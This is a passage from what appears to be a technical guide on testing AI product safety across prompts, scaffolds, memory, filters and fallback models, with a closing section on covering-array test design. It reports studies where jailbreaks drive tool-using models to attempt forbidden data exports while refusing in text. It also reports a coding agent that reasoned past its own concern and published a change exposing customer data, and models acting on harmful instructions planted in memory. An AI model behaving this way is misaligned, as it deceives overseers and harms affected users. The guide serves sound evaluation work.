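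Feng and colleagues also pair each of their 212 risky tasks with a harmless "capability twin" that requires the same work. Without the twin, an agent that can't install packages would pass as safe because it never installs a malicious one. They score an agent on a risky task only if it completed the twin in all four attempts.

### Refusing in words while acting

Tests that read only the model's text can miss forbidden actions. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens. They gave six models mock tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and law, and tried to get the models to retrieve or export restricted data. Most of the seven scenarios in each field used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training. After removing duplicates and errors, they had 17,420 runs, of which 13,533 were attacks and the rest legitimate requests.

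Each scenario ran under three system prompts that described the model's role and tools in the same way. The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety-reinforced prompt added instructions to check that an action is authorized before calling a tool, and to explain why if the model could not comply. The tool-encouraging prompt told the model to call the relevant tools before responding, on the grounds that unneeded data is better than missing data. The table gives the percentage of attack runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

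| Model | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Adding one paragraph of instructions changed GPT-5.2's result by 57 points and Claude's by 21. An evaluator who tried only one prompt could have judged GPT-5.2 fairly safe or very unsafe, depending on which prompt they used.

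Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3 percent. Claude did so in 7.2 percent of its text refusals, and the other four models in 34 to 53 percent. The safety-reinforced prompt reduced the problem, but all six models still sometimes refused in text while attempting a forbidden call. This happened in 219 runs, or about 5 percent of the attack runs under that prompt. Nearly half were in the legal scenarios, where talk of privilege and confidentiality readily triggers a text refusal.

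Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the last message, after the model had finished calling tools. A model could have looked up the records, realized what they were and declined to pass them on. That is better than a leak, and their scoring separates the two, but in a real product the restricted query would already have run.

Much of Claude's advantage came from using tools less. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74 percent of runs, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, only 11 to 24 percent had no forbidden calls, regardless of model. Fewer calls also explain DeepSeek's odd improvement under the tool-encouraging prompt, where it made about half as many as under the neutral one. A suite should therefore report how often the model used tools alongside the failure rate.

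The mock tools also unrealistically returned all their data whatever the model asked for, so in most fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. This rule wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the legitimate requests overall, but 14.2 percent for DeepSeek.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocked forbidden tool calls. It reduced the amount of restricted data that reached the models' answers, but the models attempted the calls about as often as before. Testers should log both the attempt and the outcome, since a blocked call would go through on any surface without the blocker.

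### Scaffolds

To test a scaffold, testers run the same items through it and with a direct call to the model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, did this with six models from February 2026 and four set-ups:

- **Direct:** one call to the model.
- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. Its tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
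- **Critic:** a second call to the same model reviews the first answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first may then revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer each part, and a final call combines the answers.

The items came from BBQ, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), two sets of requests that test for both unsafe compliance and needless refusal, and a sycophancy test. Gringras registered the hypotheses before collecting data and scored 60,112 runs.

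Overall, 75.9 percent of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1 percent for ReAct, 75.0 percent for the critic and 68.6 percent for map-reduce. Map-reduce scored 7.3 points lower than direct answers (95 percent confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). ReAct and the critic each scored 0.8 points lower, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating set-ups as equivalent.

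Gains and losses cancel out in these averages. The critic raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on BBQ questions where the passage gives the answer. Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points but raised scores on the refusal items by 8.4, largely because models refused fewer harmless requests. Llama 4's refusal rate on unsafe requests also fell, from 94.4 to 83.2 percent.

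The models differed most on sycophancy. Each item describes a person with stated opinions and asks a multiple-choice question, and the model passes if it doesn't pick the answer that person would like. The table gives pass rates in percent and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Change, direct to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
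| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

The average change of 0.4 points does not represent the change for either Opus or Llama. Gemini is missing because Gringras discarded its results after finding that an older version had answered those requests.

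#### How the answer options disappeared

Part of the map-reduce loss comes from how the scaffold handled the test questions. Suppose a BBQ item describes two people outside a shop, asks which of them stole something, and offers "not enough information" as one answer. The scaffold might turn this into a smaller question about who behaved more suspiciously. The call that answers it, known as a worker, doesn't receive the "not enough information" option. The final call receives the original question and its options, but also the workers' answers, which may already point to one person.

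Gringras logged the calls to check whether the workers received the answer options. The options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. Gringras then tested five models on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items, this time giving every worker the options and telling it to consider them. Opus recovered 91 percent of its loss, DeepSeek 66 percent, Mistral 63 percent and GPT-5.2 40 percent. Llama 4 recovered none of its 7.5-point loss. Some of the recovery may have come from the added instruction, but the missing options clearly mattered for most of the models.

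In a separate experiment on format, Gringras gave five models 220 items both as multiple-choice and as open questions. The models passed 33.7 percent of the sycophancy items as multiple-choice and 53.3 percent as open questions. On BBQ the scores were 94.3 and 99.2 percent. A judge model scored the open answers and a program scored the multiple-choice ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scorer.

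Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions on sycophancy, which the repair did not cover. Lost options don't explain this difference, but Gringras offers a tentative explanation. When Opus split up the questions, it carried the person's politics, values or opinions into the smaller questions about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for Llama. Opus passed 18.7 percent of the items where this happened and 46.0 percent of the others, and Llama showed a similar gap. However, the items where these details carried over may have been harder.

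The 7.3-point loss is therefore a poor predictor for a product whose users ask open questions, which have no options to lose. But the same kind of scaffold can lose other information. If the pharmacy's assistant split up a question about painkillers, the worker looking up dosages might not be told that the customer takes a blood thinner. Testers can look for this by logging the input to every call and checking that it contains the facts that call needs for a safe answer.

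A scaffold's prompts can change test results even when its structure stays the same. Gringras held the number of calls at four and changed only how forcefully the prompts told the model to look for bias. The most forceful version lowered BBQ scores for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, as models more often said the passage didn't contain the answer when it did. Testers should therefore use the product's actual prompts.

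Gringras's scaffolds were simple versions written for the study. Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also helped build the study's software. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss falls to 5.6 points, and the small losses for ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant.

### Coding agents

Real products can differ more than these simple scaffolds. Feng and colleagues ran 11 models in up to five coding scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4 percent of the scored tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and on 77.0 percent in Codex. It completed 96.2 percent of the harmless versions of the tasks in both, so skill doesn't explain the gap. Other models varied less. Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 20.9 to 28.7 percent across four scaffolds, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 56.5 to 63.6 percent.

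Their scoring counts a task as harmful if any of its four runs is harmful, which makes differences look larger than they would in single runs. If every task carried the same independent risk on each run, rates of 28.4 and 77.0 percent would correspond to about 8 and 31 percent per run, which is still nearly a fourfold difference.

Feng and colleagues suggest that instructions to keep working are one cause. Codex's prompt instructs the model to continue until it has completely resolved the request, while Mini-SWE-agent's has no such line. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi K3 to let anyone download a company's support files without logging in. Kimi reasoned that this would expose customers' data and that it should pause, but then concluded that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out stopping to ask, and published the change. In another run of the same task, it concluded that the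 same instruction did not justify bypassing safety judgment, and stopped. These are individual transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol was only slightly worse in Codex than elsewhere, so the instruction may affect some models and not others.

Feng and colleagues also used permissive settings, turning off the approval steps in Codex and Claude Code so that agents could run unattended. Their results describe those products in their most autonomous mode, rather than a configuration in which the user approves each command.

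Tests of skill are poor predictors of safety differences this large. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold changed the coding task completion rate by at most 8 percentage points. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and found that switching scaffolds changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. Exceptions included a 14-point lead for one scaffold with one model. A developer who sees equal coding scores in two scaffolds still has to test safety in both.

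### When the scorer creates the difference

All of these comparisons depend on a scorer, which can produce a difference in scores even when the model's behavior hasn't changed. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses under 12 sets of instructions that were worded differently but defined harm the same way.

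The share of DeepSeek V3 responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent across 12 judge prompts. Some of the prompts differed in approach, for example by asking the judge to assess each claim separately, but rewording a prompt without changing its approach moved the score by up to 20.1 points. A team that reworded its judge prompt between testing a chat app and testing an API could easily report a large safety difference that didn't exist.

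The effect varies by model and subject. GPT-4.1's score moved by only 2.1 points. Scores on requests involving copyrighted text moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4, so disputed copyright cases account for much of the effect. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was most accurate, and tested only one judge model in the main experiment.

Keeping the scorer the same is necessary but not sufficient, because a scaffold changes the style of the answers. Gringras compared a judge model with a simpler program that searched for refusal phrases. Under map-reduce, the program's scores showed agreement between models on whether to refuse falling by 28.6 points, while the judge's scores showed no change. On borderline requests, the program's scores showed DeepSeek getting worse by 14.2 points, while the judge's showed it improving by 3.6. Scaffolds produce a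 lot of long reasoning around answers, which can cause errors in phrase matching.

Unreadable answers can have a similar effect. Under map-reduce, the scoring program could not extract a choice from 5.7 percent of Opus's multiple-choice answers, compared with 0.3 percent for direct calls. Gringras found that Opus lost 14.7 points if those answers counted as unsafe and 10.7 if they were left out. Both figures are useful because a garbled answer may be a real fault in a product, but a different fault from a biased one.

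Testers can guard against these errors by removing traces of the scaffold before scoring and hiding from the judge which configuration produced each answer. People should then score a sample from every configuration, because a judge that is accurate on short chat replies may be wrong about long agent transcripts. Where a program can check the outcome directly, as with the fake passwords, testers don't need a judge, but they still have to read some of the answers. While testing commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found an apparent 48-point gap on a test of factual knowledge that was caused by a bug in the pattern used to extract answers.

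## Testing memory and filtering layers

A product usually gives every customer the same system prompt and scaffold, but the memory it stores for each customer is different and changes with every conversation. Two people can ask the pharmacy's assistant the same question on the same day and get different answers because it has stored different information about them. A test result for a product with memory therefore means little unless the testers state what the memory contained when the test began.

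### Starting states for memory

A suite needs at least four starting states.

| State | How testers prepare it | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Turn the feature off and remove any memory tools | (baseline) |
| On and empty | Use a new account with nothing saved | The instructions and tools that come with memory |
| Ordinary long history | Load weeks of realistic, harmless use | Personal details and a longer input |
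| History with errors or hostile content | Load the same history with a few entries changed | The bad entries |

Turning on a product's memory feature can change the model's behavior even before any facts are saved, because the model usually receives extra instructions and tools for saving and finding them.

The right answer can also depend on the state of the assistant's memory, so testers have to write an expected answer for each state. Suppose a customer asks about taking two painkillers together. If memory is off or empty, the assistant should ask what else she takes. If her history mentions a blood thinner, the assistant should take that into account. If a saved note wrongly says she has stopped taking the blood thinner, a careful assistant would check with her before relying on it.

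Testers can write a history directly into the memory store, which is quick and exact, or they can build one by holding conversations with the product. The second method takes longer but also tests the saving step, where the software might fail to save the blood thinner or record a passing joke as a fact. Either way, every run should start from a clean copy of the store, as with the tool sandbox.

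A memory test also has to run over several sessions. Within one session, the earlier messages are still in the model's input, so the model can use a fact even if memory is broken. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) used four sessions per run and wiped the conversation history between them. The first session saved an entry, the next two covered other topics, and the fourth tested whether the entry affected what the model did. Running several sessions also gives errors time to build up, as the product saves one answer and the model uses it for the next.

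### What MemEvoBench found

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this build-up in nine models released in 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The benchmark has 108 advice questions and 83 workflow tasks. The advice questions cover subjects such as healthcare, finance and food safety, and the memory for them mixes accurate entries with misleading ones. The misleading entries are mostly true but leave out a warning or generalize too far. For example, several might report that coffee relieved a headache without mentioning when coffee would be a bad idea. In the workflow tasks, the model uses tools such as email, and its memory holds records of earlier jobs, some of them done carelessly.

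Each case has three rounds of related questions, and the software saves the model's answer to memory after every round. Xie and colleagues ran every test with and without biased feedback from another language model, which plays a user who praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious answers. They also compared three configurations: a standard system prompt, a prompt with added safety guidelines, and a set-up with a tool for correcting misleading memories before answering. The last set-up also had web search for the advice questions.

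GPT-5.2 judged the answers and counted one as a failure if it encouraged the risk, played it down or failed to warn about it. The table gives the nine models' average failure rate in percent, calculated from their individual results. Each cell shows the rate for the first round, then the third.

| Configuration | Advice | Advice, biased feedback | Workflow | Workflow, biased feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
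| Standard prompt | 76.2 → 75.2 | 76.2 → 85.5 | 75.6 → 84.3 | 74.5 → 90.1 |
| Safety prompt | 55.5 → 54.5 | 55.0 → 69.6 | 72.3 → 83.4 | 73.5 → 87.0 |
| Correction tool | 38.3 → 35.4 | 38.7 → 49.9 | 68.5 → 75.7 | 70.8 → 81.9 |

The safety prompt helped a good deal with advice but hardly at all with workflows. The correction tool worked better, though biased feedback reduced its benefit too. GPT-5 had the lowest first-round failure rate on advice under the standard prompt, at 49 percent, but its rate rose to 78 percent by the third round with biased feedback.

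These rates don't show how much harm memory itself causes, so Xie and colleagues reran some models without it. On first-round advice questions, Gemini's failure rate fell from 67 to 27 percent, and the rate for Qwen3-32B, a small open model, fell from 85 to 51 percent. On workflow tasks, removing memory made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B failed 77 percent of the time with memory and 78 percent without it. The misleading tool results in those tasks may cause the failures on their own. Xie and colleagues conclude that the risk comes from memory, but their results support this only for advice.

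The control also shows that failures can rise between rounds without any build-up. Without memory, Qwen3-32B's workflow failures still rose from 78 to 89 percent by the third round, evidently because the later tasks are harder. Comparing the same round with and without biased feedback measures build-up more fairly. In the third round under the standard prompt, feedback added about 10 percentage points to the failure rate on advice and 6 on workflows. A suite can also run the later tasks from the original starting state to separate build-up from task difficulty.

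MemEvoBench compares a partly misleading memory with no memory, not with an accurate history of the same length. Some of the gap on advice could therefore come from simply having a long history. The ordinary-history state is meant to separate the effect of misleading memories from the effect of having a long history.

Test results also depend on the memory software. Xie and colleagues repeated some tests with A-MEM, a system that organizes entries instead of just adding them to a list. Qwen3-32B's first-round workflow failure rate fell from 77 to 60 percent. But the correction tool, which had helped with the simple memory, raised the rate to 74 percent when used with A-MEM. Testers should use the product's own memory system, because a fix that works with one system can increase failures with another.

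### When a safe score means the model did nothing

Memory tests can also make a model look safer than it is. In Leong's study, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never acted on a harmful instruction from memory in 40 runs each. Zero failures in 40 runs would normally suggest a true failure rate below about 7 percent. But the last session asked only for a draft email, and the harmful action required sending one, which these models almost never did for any reason. When Leong asked the models to send a message in a small follow-up, they acted on the harmful instruction in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

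Leong had already corrected two other results that were falsely reassuring. A bug in the memory tool had lowered the failure rates in an earlier version of the study, and one early screen found few problems because the models could not retrieve the document containing the instruction.

A suite should therefore log whether the product saved the entry, whether the model retrieved it, and whether the model then took the harmful action. It should also include a matching harmless test, like those Feng and colleagues used for coding agents. Here, that would be a task that calls for sending an ordinary email.

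### Which layer stopped the request

Filters create a similar problem, because a blocked request looks safe whichever layer blocked it. If the model itself refused, it will probably refuse on other surfaces too. If the developer's filter blocked the request, the result applies only to surfaces with that filter. If the pharmacy's own keyword filter blocked it, that filter protects only the pharmacy's customers.

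*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) shows how much API moderation can distort a comparison between models. The benchmark covers 335 kinds of risk drawn from laws and policies, and it sent 2,680 harmful requests in four languages to each of 14 models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, while the other twelve ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two perfect scores came entirely from moderation in the companies' APIs, which blocked every request before the model ran, so they don't measure how either model would respond if a request got past the filter.

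Perfect blocking also needs scrutiny. Some of the requests are fairly mild, and several other models answered nearly everything in the category on advice in heavily regulated industries. A filter that blocked all of these requests would probably block a lot of ordinary work too. Alternatively, the companies may have restricted the test accounts. Sending harmless requests from the same accounts would have helped to settle this, but *AIR-BENCH Live* did not measure how often the moderation blocks them.

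To separate the layers, testers run the same items with filters on and with filters off. The run with filters on describes what users get, and the other describes the model behind them. The two are connected by a simple formula:

harmful requests that succeed = share the model complies with × share of *those* that the filter misses

The combined failure rate of a model and its filter is easy to get wrong. Suppose the model complies with 4 percent of harmful requests and the filter misses 10 percent of all harmful requests. Multiplying these gives 0.4 percent, but the requests that get past the model may be unusual ones that also confuse the filter. If the filter misses half of them, the true rate is 2 percent. Testers can find the right number only by checking both layers on the same requests.

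Outside testers usually can't switch off a developer's filters, so they depend on the labels returned with each response. Claude's API gives a category when it can: cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or general harms. According to Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5, the model's own refusals can carry the same "refusal" label as a filter's, and the category identifies which filter acted. But the category can be empty when a refusal fits none of the named areas, according to *Refusals and fallback* in Anthropic's developer documentation, so testers can't conclude from an empty category that the model itself refused. Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stores these labels with each result. Blocks by an operator's own filters will appear only in the operator's logs.

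Many test prompts ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic warns that such instructions can trigger a block under the reasoning category, even when they are in a system prompt or tool description. A tester who saw only the refusal might think the question's subject caused it.

Filters can also stop an answer partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished text, but a product that displays answers as the model writes them may already have shown it to the user. Testers should record what appeared on the screen as well as the final status.

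### Missed harm and wrongly blocked requests

A stricter filter misses less harm but blocks more legitimate requests, so a suite has to measure both errors. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested 48 configurations of Mistral-7B, a small open model, by combining four safety instructions, each on or off, with three filter settings. A classifier estimated the probability that each exchange was harmful. The "mild" filter replaced the answer with a refusal when that probability was 50 percent or above, while the "strict" filter did so only at 80 percent or above, so the strict setting blocks less despite its name.

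Abdulkadir ran 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests through each configuration. The table gives the percentage of final results that the classifier rated harmful.

| Configuration | Malware | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions, no filter | 48 | 98 | 42 |
| No safety instructions, mild filter | 44 | 90 | 22 |
| No safety instructions, strict filter | 38 | 90 | 32 |
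| All four instructions, no filter | 50 | 96 | 32 |
| All four instructions, mild filter | 40 | 90 | 22 |

With only 50 requests per set, each malware figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so most of the differences in that column could be due to chance.

More seriously, the same classifier both filtered the answers and scored them. The mild filter substitutes a refusal for every answer that the classifier rates at least 50 percent likely to be harmful, yet the classifier still counted 90 percent of the filtered jailbreak results as harmful. Either the scoring used a lower threshold than the filter, or the classifier marked refusals as harmful because its input also included the jailbreak. In the second case, many of the jailbreaks counted as successful had been blocked.

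The last column counts final results that the classifier still flagged, so it doesn't measure wrongly blocked requests either. In the unfiltered run, the classifier flagged 42 percent of the answers to harmless requests. If it used the same threshold when filtering, the mild setting would have replaced about that share with refusals, making the product nearly useless.

A better design has people or a different model label the answers independently, and saves the classifier's probability for each one. Testers can then calculate the missed harm and the wrongful blocks at any threshold from a single unfiltered run. This works for single answers but not for long conversations, where a block changes the rest of the exchange.

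Even a low rate of wrongful blocks matters, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90 percent of harmful requests but also blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly block 90 and wrongly block 999.

Developers rarely publish these rates for their own filters, but Anthropic's billing policy provides indirect evidence. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, and says it does so only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those categories were biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction. They did not include cybersecurity or general harms, which suggests that false positives are more common there.

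### One model with and without added safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, but Fable 5 has added filters, so comparing them is close to a natural experiment with filters on and off. The added filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development, and for attempts to train another model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits. Fable 5 performed only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Opus 4.8 was answering the requests that Fable 5's filters flagged.

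At the launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in Anthropic's apps, while the API refused them unless the operator had set up a fallback. Some other interfaces always switched to Opus, and customers couldn't change this.

Independent evaluators then had to decide whose answers they were scoring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes two approaches. Artificial Analysis let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged tasks, about 8 percent of its index, and published a blended score. Vals AI published two scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable got 93.18 percent with fallback and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures, so Opus supplied nearly 38 points of the higher score. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable from second place to 94th.

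Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports the two models' results separately. In Claude Code, Fable passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone, and 17.6 percent of the flagged tasks, where Opus took over, were passed. Separating the results required searching the logs, because Claude Code recorded each switch there and not in the answer. The gap doesn't measure the difference between the models, since the flagged tasks were mostly on scientific subjects and may have been harder or easier than the rest.

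In a safety test, a refusal counts as a success on a harmful request and a failure on its harmless counterpart, so neither scoring rule used for the benchmarks can be applied directly. A safety report on Fable should give the share of requests that the filters blocked, the failure rate of Fable's own answers, and the failure rate of the answers from Opus. The product's overall failure rate combines these three figures. Measuring the model's behavior on the blocked requests would require Mythos or a helpful-only version, which few outsiders can use.

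In the first days after launch, Anthropic's safeguard for frontier AI development was hidden from users, so even careful logging would not have been enough. Anthropic had expected the hidden version to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to a passage quoted by thezvi. The company later made the safeguard visible, and tests of AI research tasks from before and after that change may not be comparable.

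### Fallback in the current versions

As of late November 2026, Claude's API still refuses flagged requests by default. An operator can instead have a substitute model handle them, and can either let Anthropic choose the substitute or name up to three. Naming the substitute gives testers more stable conditions, because Anthropic doesn't publish its choices for each model and may change them. Filters can now refuse requests to newer and cheaper models such as Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as well as to Fable.

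A fallback can distort later tests. For about an hour afterward, the API sends further turns of the conversation straight to the substitute model without trying the original. It identifies the conversation by a fingerprint of the messages so far, so a tester who repeats the same scripted conversation five times in an hour may get the original model, Fable, in the first run and the substitute, Opus, in the other four. These later answers lack the usual marker of a switch, but each response still includes the name of the model that wrote it.

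Heavy traffic can also change the result. If the substitute is overloaded or the operator has reached its usage limit, the API returns the refusal instead. A large test run could cause this by itself and record refusals that ordinary customers would not see.

Fallback complicates memory tests as well. If Opus answers part of the first session and the product saves those answers, Fable begins the next session with a history that Opus partly wrote. The log for each session should therefore record which model wrote each saved answer.

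Anthropic says it is working to make Fable's safeguards more precise and reduce false positives, so testers need to rerun the harmless requests after each update.

Anthropic kept the same arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on November 9, but its late-November documentation on refusals covers Fable 5 and 5.1 without mentioning 5.2. Anyone testing Fable 5.2 should check which model wrote each answer rather than assume the 5.1 rules still apply.

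## How many configurations there are and what testing them costs

A test matrix is a table with one column for each factor that varies between products and one row for each configuration to test. Suppose a developer wants to test one model across six factors. The values are invented but follow the layers described so far.

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None, consumer app, coding agent, typical operator, permissive operator | 5 |
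| Tool set | None, web search, code execution, email | 4 |
| Memory | Off, ordinary history, history with errors | 3 |
| Filters | Off, standard, strict | 3 |
| Reasoning | Low, medium, high | 3 |
| Age group | Adult, under 18 | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,080 configurations, but some of these don't exist. Suppose the developer allows people under 18 to use only the consumer app, and never turns off their filters. Adults can then have any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 540 configurations, and under-18s can have any of 1 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72, for a total of 612. Testing the other 468 would waste money and could produce alarming results about configurations nobody can use.

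### Covering arrays

A tester who can't test all 612 configurations can choose a few that each check many combinations. Each row of this matrix contains 15 pairs of values, such as web search with strict filters, and the whole matrix has only 159 allowed pairs. A two-way covering array is a set of rows in which every allowed pair appears at least once. More generally, in a t-way array, which has strength t, every allowed combination of values of any t factors appears in at least one row (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*).

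The factors with the most values set the minimum size of an array. Five system prompts and four tool sets make 20 pairs, and each row covers only one of these pairs, so a two-way array needs at least 20 rows. The next-largest factor has three values, so a three-way array needs at least 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 rows.

Twenty rows would be enough for the full 1,080 configurations, but the age rules raise the minimum to 21. Under-18 accounts have to appear with all four tool sets, always with the consumer prompt, which takes four rows. Adults use the consumer app too, which takes a fifth. The other four prompts need 4 × 4 = 16 rows. This array reaches the minimum:

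| Row | System prompt | Tools | Memory | Filters | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Off | Off | Low | Adult |
| 2 | None | Search | Ordinary | Standard | Medium | Adult |
| 3 | None | Code | Errors | Strict | High | Adult |
| 4 | None | Email | Ordinary | Standard | Medium | Adult |
| 5 | Coding agent | None | Ordinary | Strict | Medium | Adult |
| 6 | Coding agent | Search | Off | Standard | High | Adult |
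| 7 | Coding agent | Code | Ordinary | Off | Medium | Adult |
| 8 | Coding agent | Email | Errors | Standard | Low | Adult |
| 9 | Typical operator | None | Errors | Standard | Medium | Adult |
| 10 | Typical operator | Search | Ordinary | Strict | Low | Adult |
| 11 | Typical operator | Code | Off | Standard | Medium | Adult |
| 12 | Typical operator | Email | Ordinary | Off | High | Adult |
| 13 | Permissive operator | None | Ordinary | Standard | High | Adult |
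| 14 | Permissive operator | Search | Errors | Off | Medium | Adult |
| 15 | Permissive operator | Code | Ordinary | Standard | Low | Adult |
| 16 | Permissive operator | Email | Off | Strict | Medium | Adult |
| 17 | Consumer app | None | Off | Standard | Low | Under 18 |
| 18 | Consumer app | Search | Ordinary | Strict | Medium | Under 18 |
| 19 | Consumer app | Code | Errors | Standard | High | Under 18 |
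| 20 | Consumer app | Email | Ordinary | Strict | Low | Under 18 |
| 21 | Consumer app | Search | Ordinary | Off | Medium | Adult |

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the smallest two-way array for on/off factors is easy, but becomes NP-hard when some pairs are forbidden. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly, so most testers use software that finds a small array but not always the smallest. *SeqTG* (2026) tested two standard tools, PICT and Jenny, on 100 random problems and reports that they used about 40 percent of their rows to cover the final 10 percent of pairs. A tester short of money could stop early and list the pairs left out.

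Arrays grow slowly as factors are added because each new factor adds a column to the existing rows. Adding language as a factor with three values would triple the 612 configurations in the example to 1,836. The prompts and tools determine the minimum number of rows, which would stay the same, though the actual array might need a few more. Adding a sixth system prompt would require at least four more rows, one for each tool set.

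For n factors with v values each, the size of a t-way array is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Going from 10 factors to 100 therefore roughly doubles the size, while going from pairs to triples multiplies it by about v. For this reason, NIST advises testers to keep the number of values per factor below about 10, and not to worry about having hundreds of factors. In *Better Safe Than Sorry!* (Stöckle, Sammereier and colleagues, 2023), 20 rows covered all pairs of 507 on/off security settings for Windows, 70 rows covered all triples, and 209 covered all combinations of four settings.

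### Why testing pairs can be enough

A two-way array is useful only if most faults depend on one or two factors. The evidence that they do comes from ordinary software. In *Combinatorial Software Testing* (2009), Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues describe a web server in which a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40 percent of failures. Pairs of values caused another 30 percent, and three or fewer values accounted for almost 90 percent in total. Other studies they cite found that pairwise testing could catch from 50 to 97 percent of faults.

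Some faults appear only when more than two factors combine. In 15 years of recall data for medical devices, NIST found an error that required four conditions at once: the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. A two-way array would probably miss it. Kuhn summarized six studies in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* and found that no failure involved more than four to six factors, but called the evidence "certainly not conclusive." One of the six studies used errors that researchers had planted.

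NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering four-way to six-way combinations for very strong assurance. Compared with testing every configuration, this saves a lot of work in a system with hundreds of settings but much less in the six-factor example. There, a four-way array would need at least 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 rows, a five-way array at least 540, and a six-way array all 612 configurations.

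*Test them all, is it worth it?* (Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues, 2017) reports a rare exhaustive test of ordinary software. The researchers built and ran all 26,257 configurations of JHipster, which generates the code for web applications from a list of options. This took 4,376 hours of computer time, plus eight person-months to set up the tests. They found that 35.7 percent of the configurations failed, mostly because of six faults that each involved up to four options. The 12 configurations that JHipster's developers had been routinely testing revealed none of the six. Pairwise sampling and choosing configurations that differ as much as possible both found more faults than those 12, though the larger samples could exceed the project's testing budget.

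### Runs per configuration

With 200 test items and five repeats of each, every configuration takes 1,000 runs. Testing all 612 configurations takes 612,000 runs, and testing the 21-row array, with one configuration per row, takes 21,000.

The number of runs limits how low a failure rate testers can establish, even if nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

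(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

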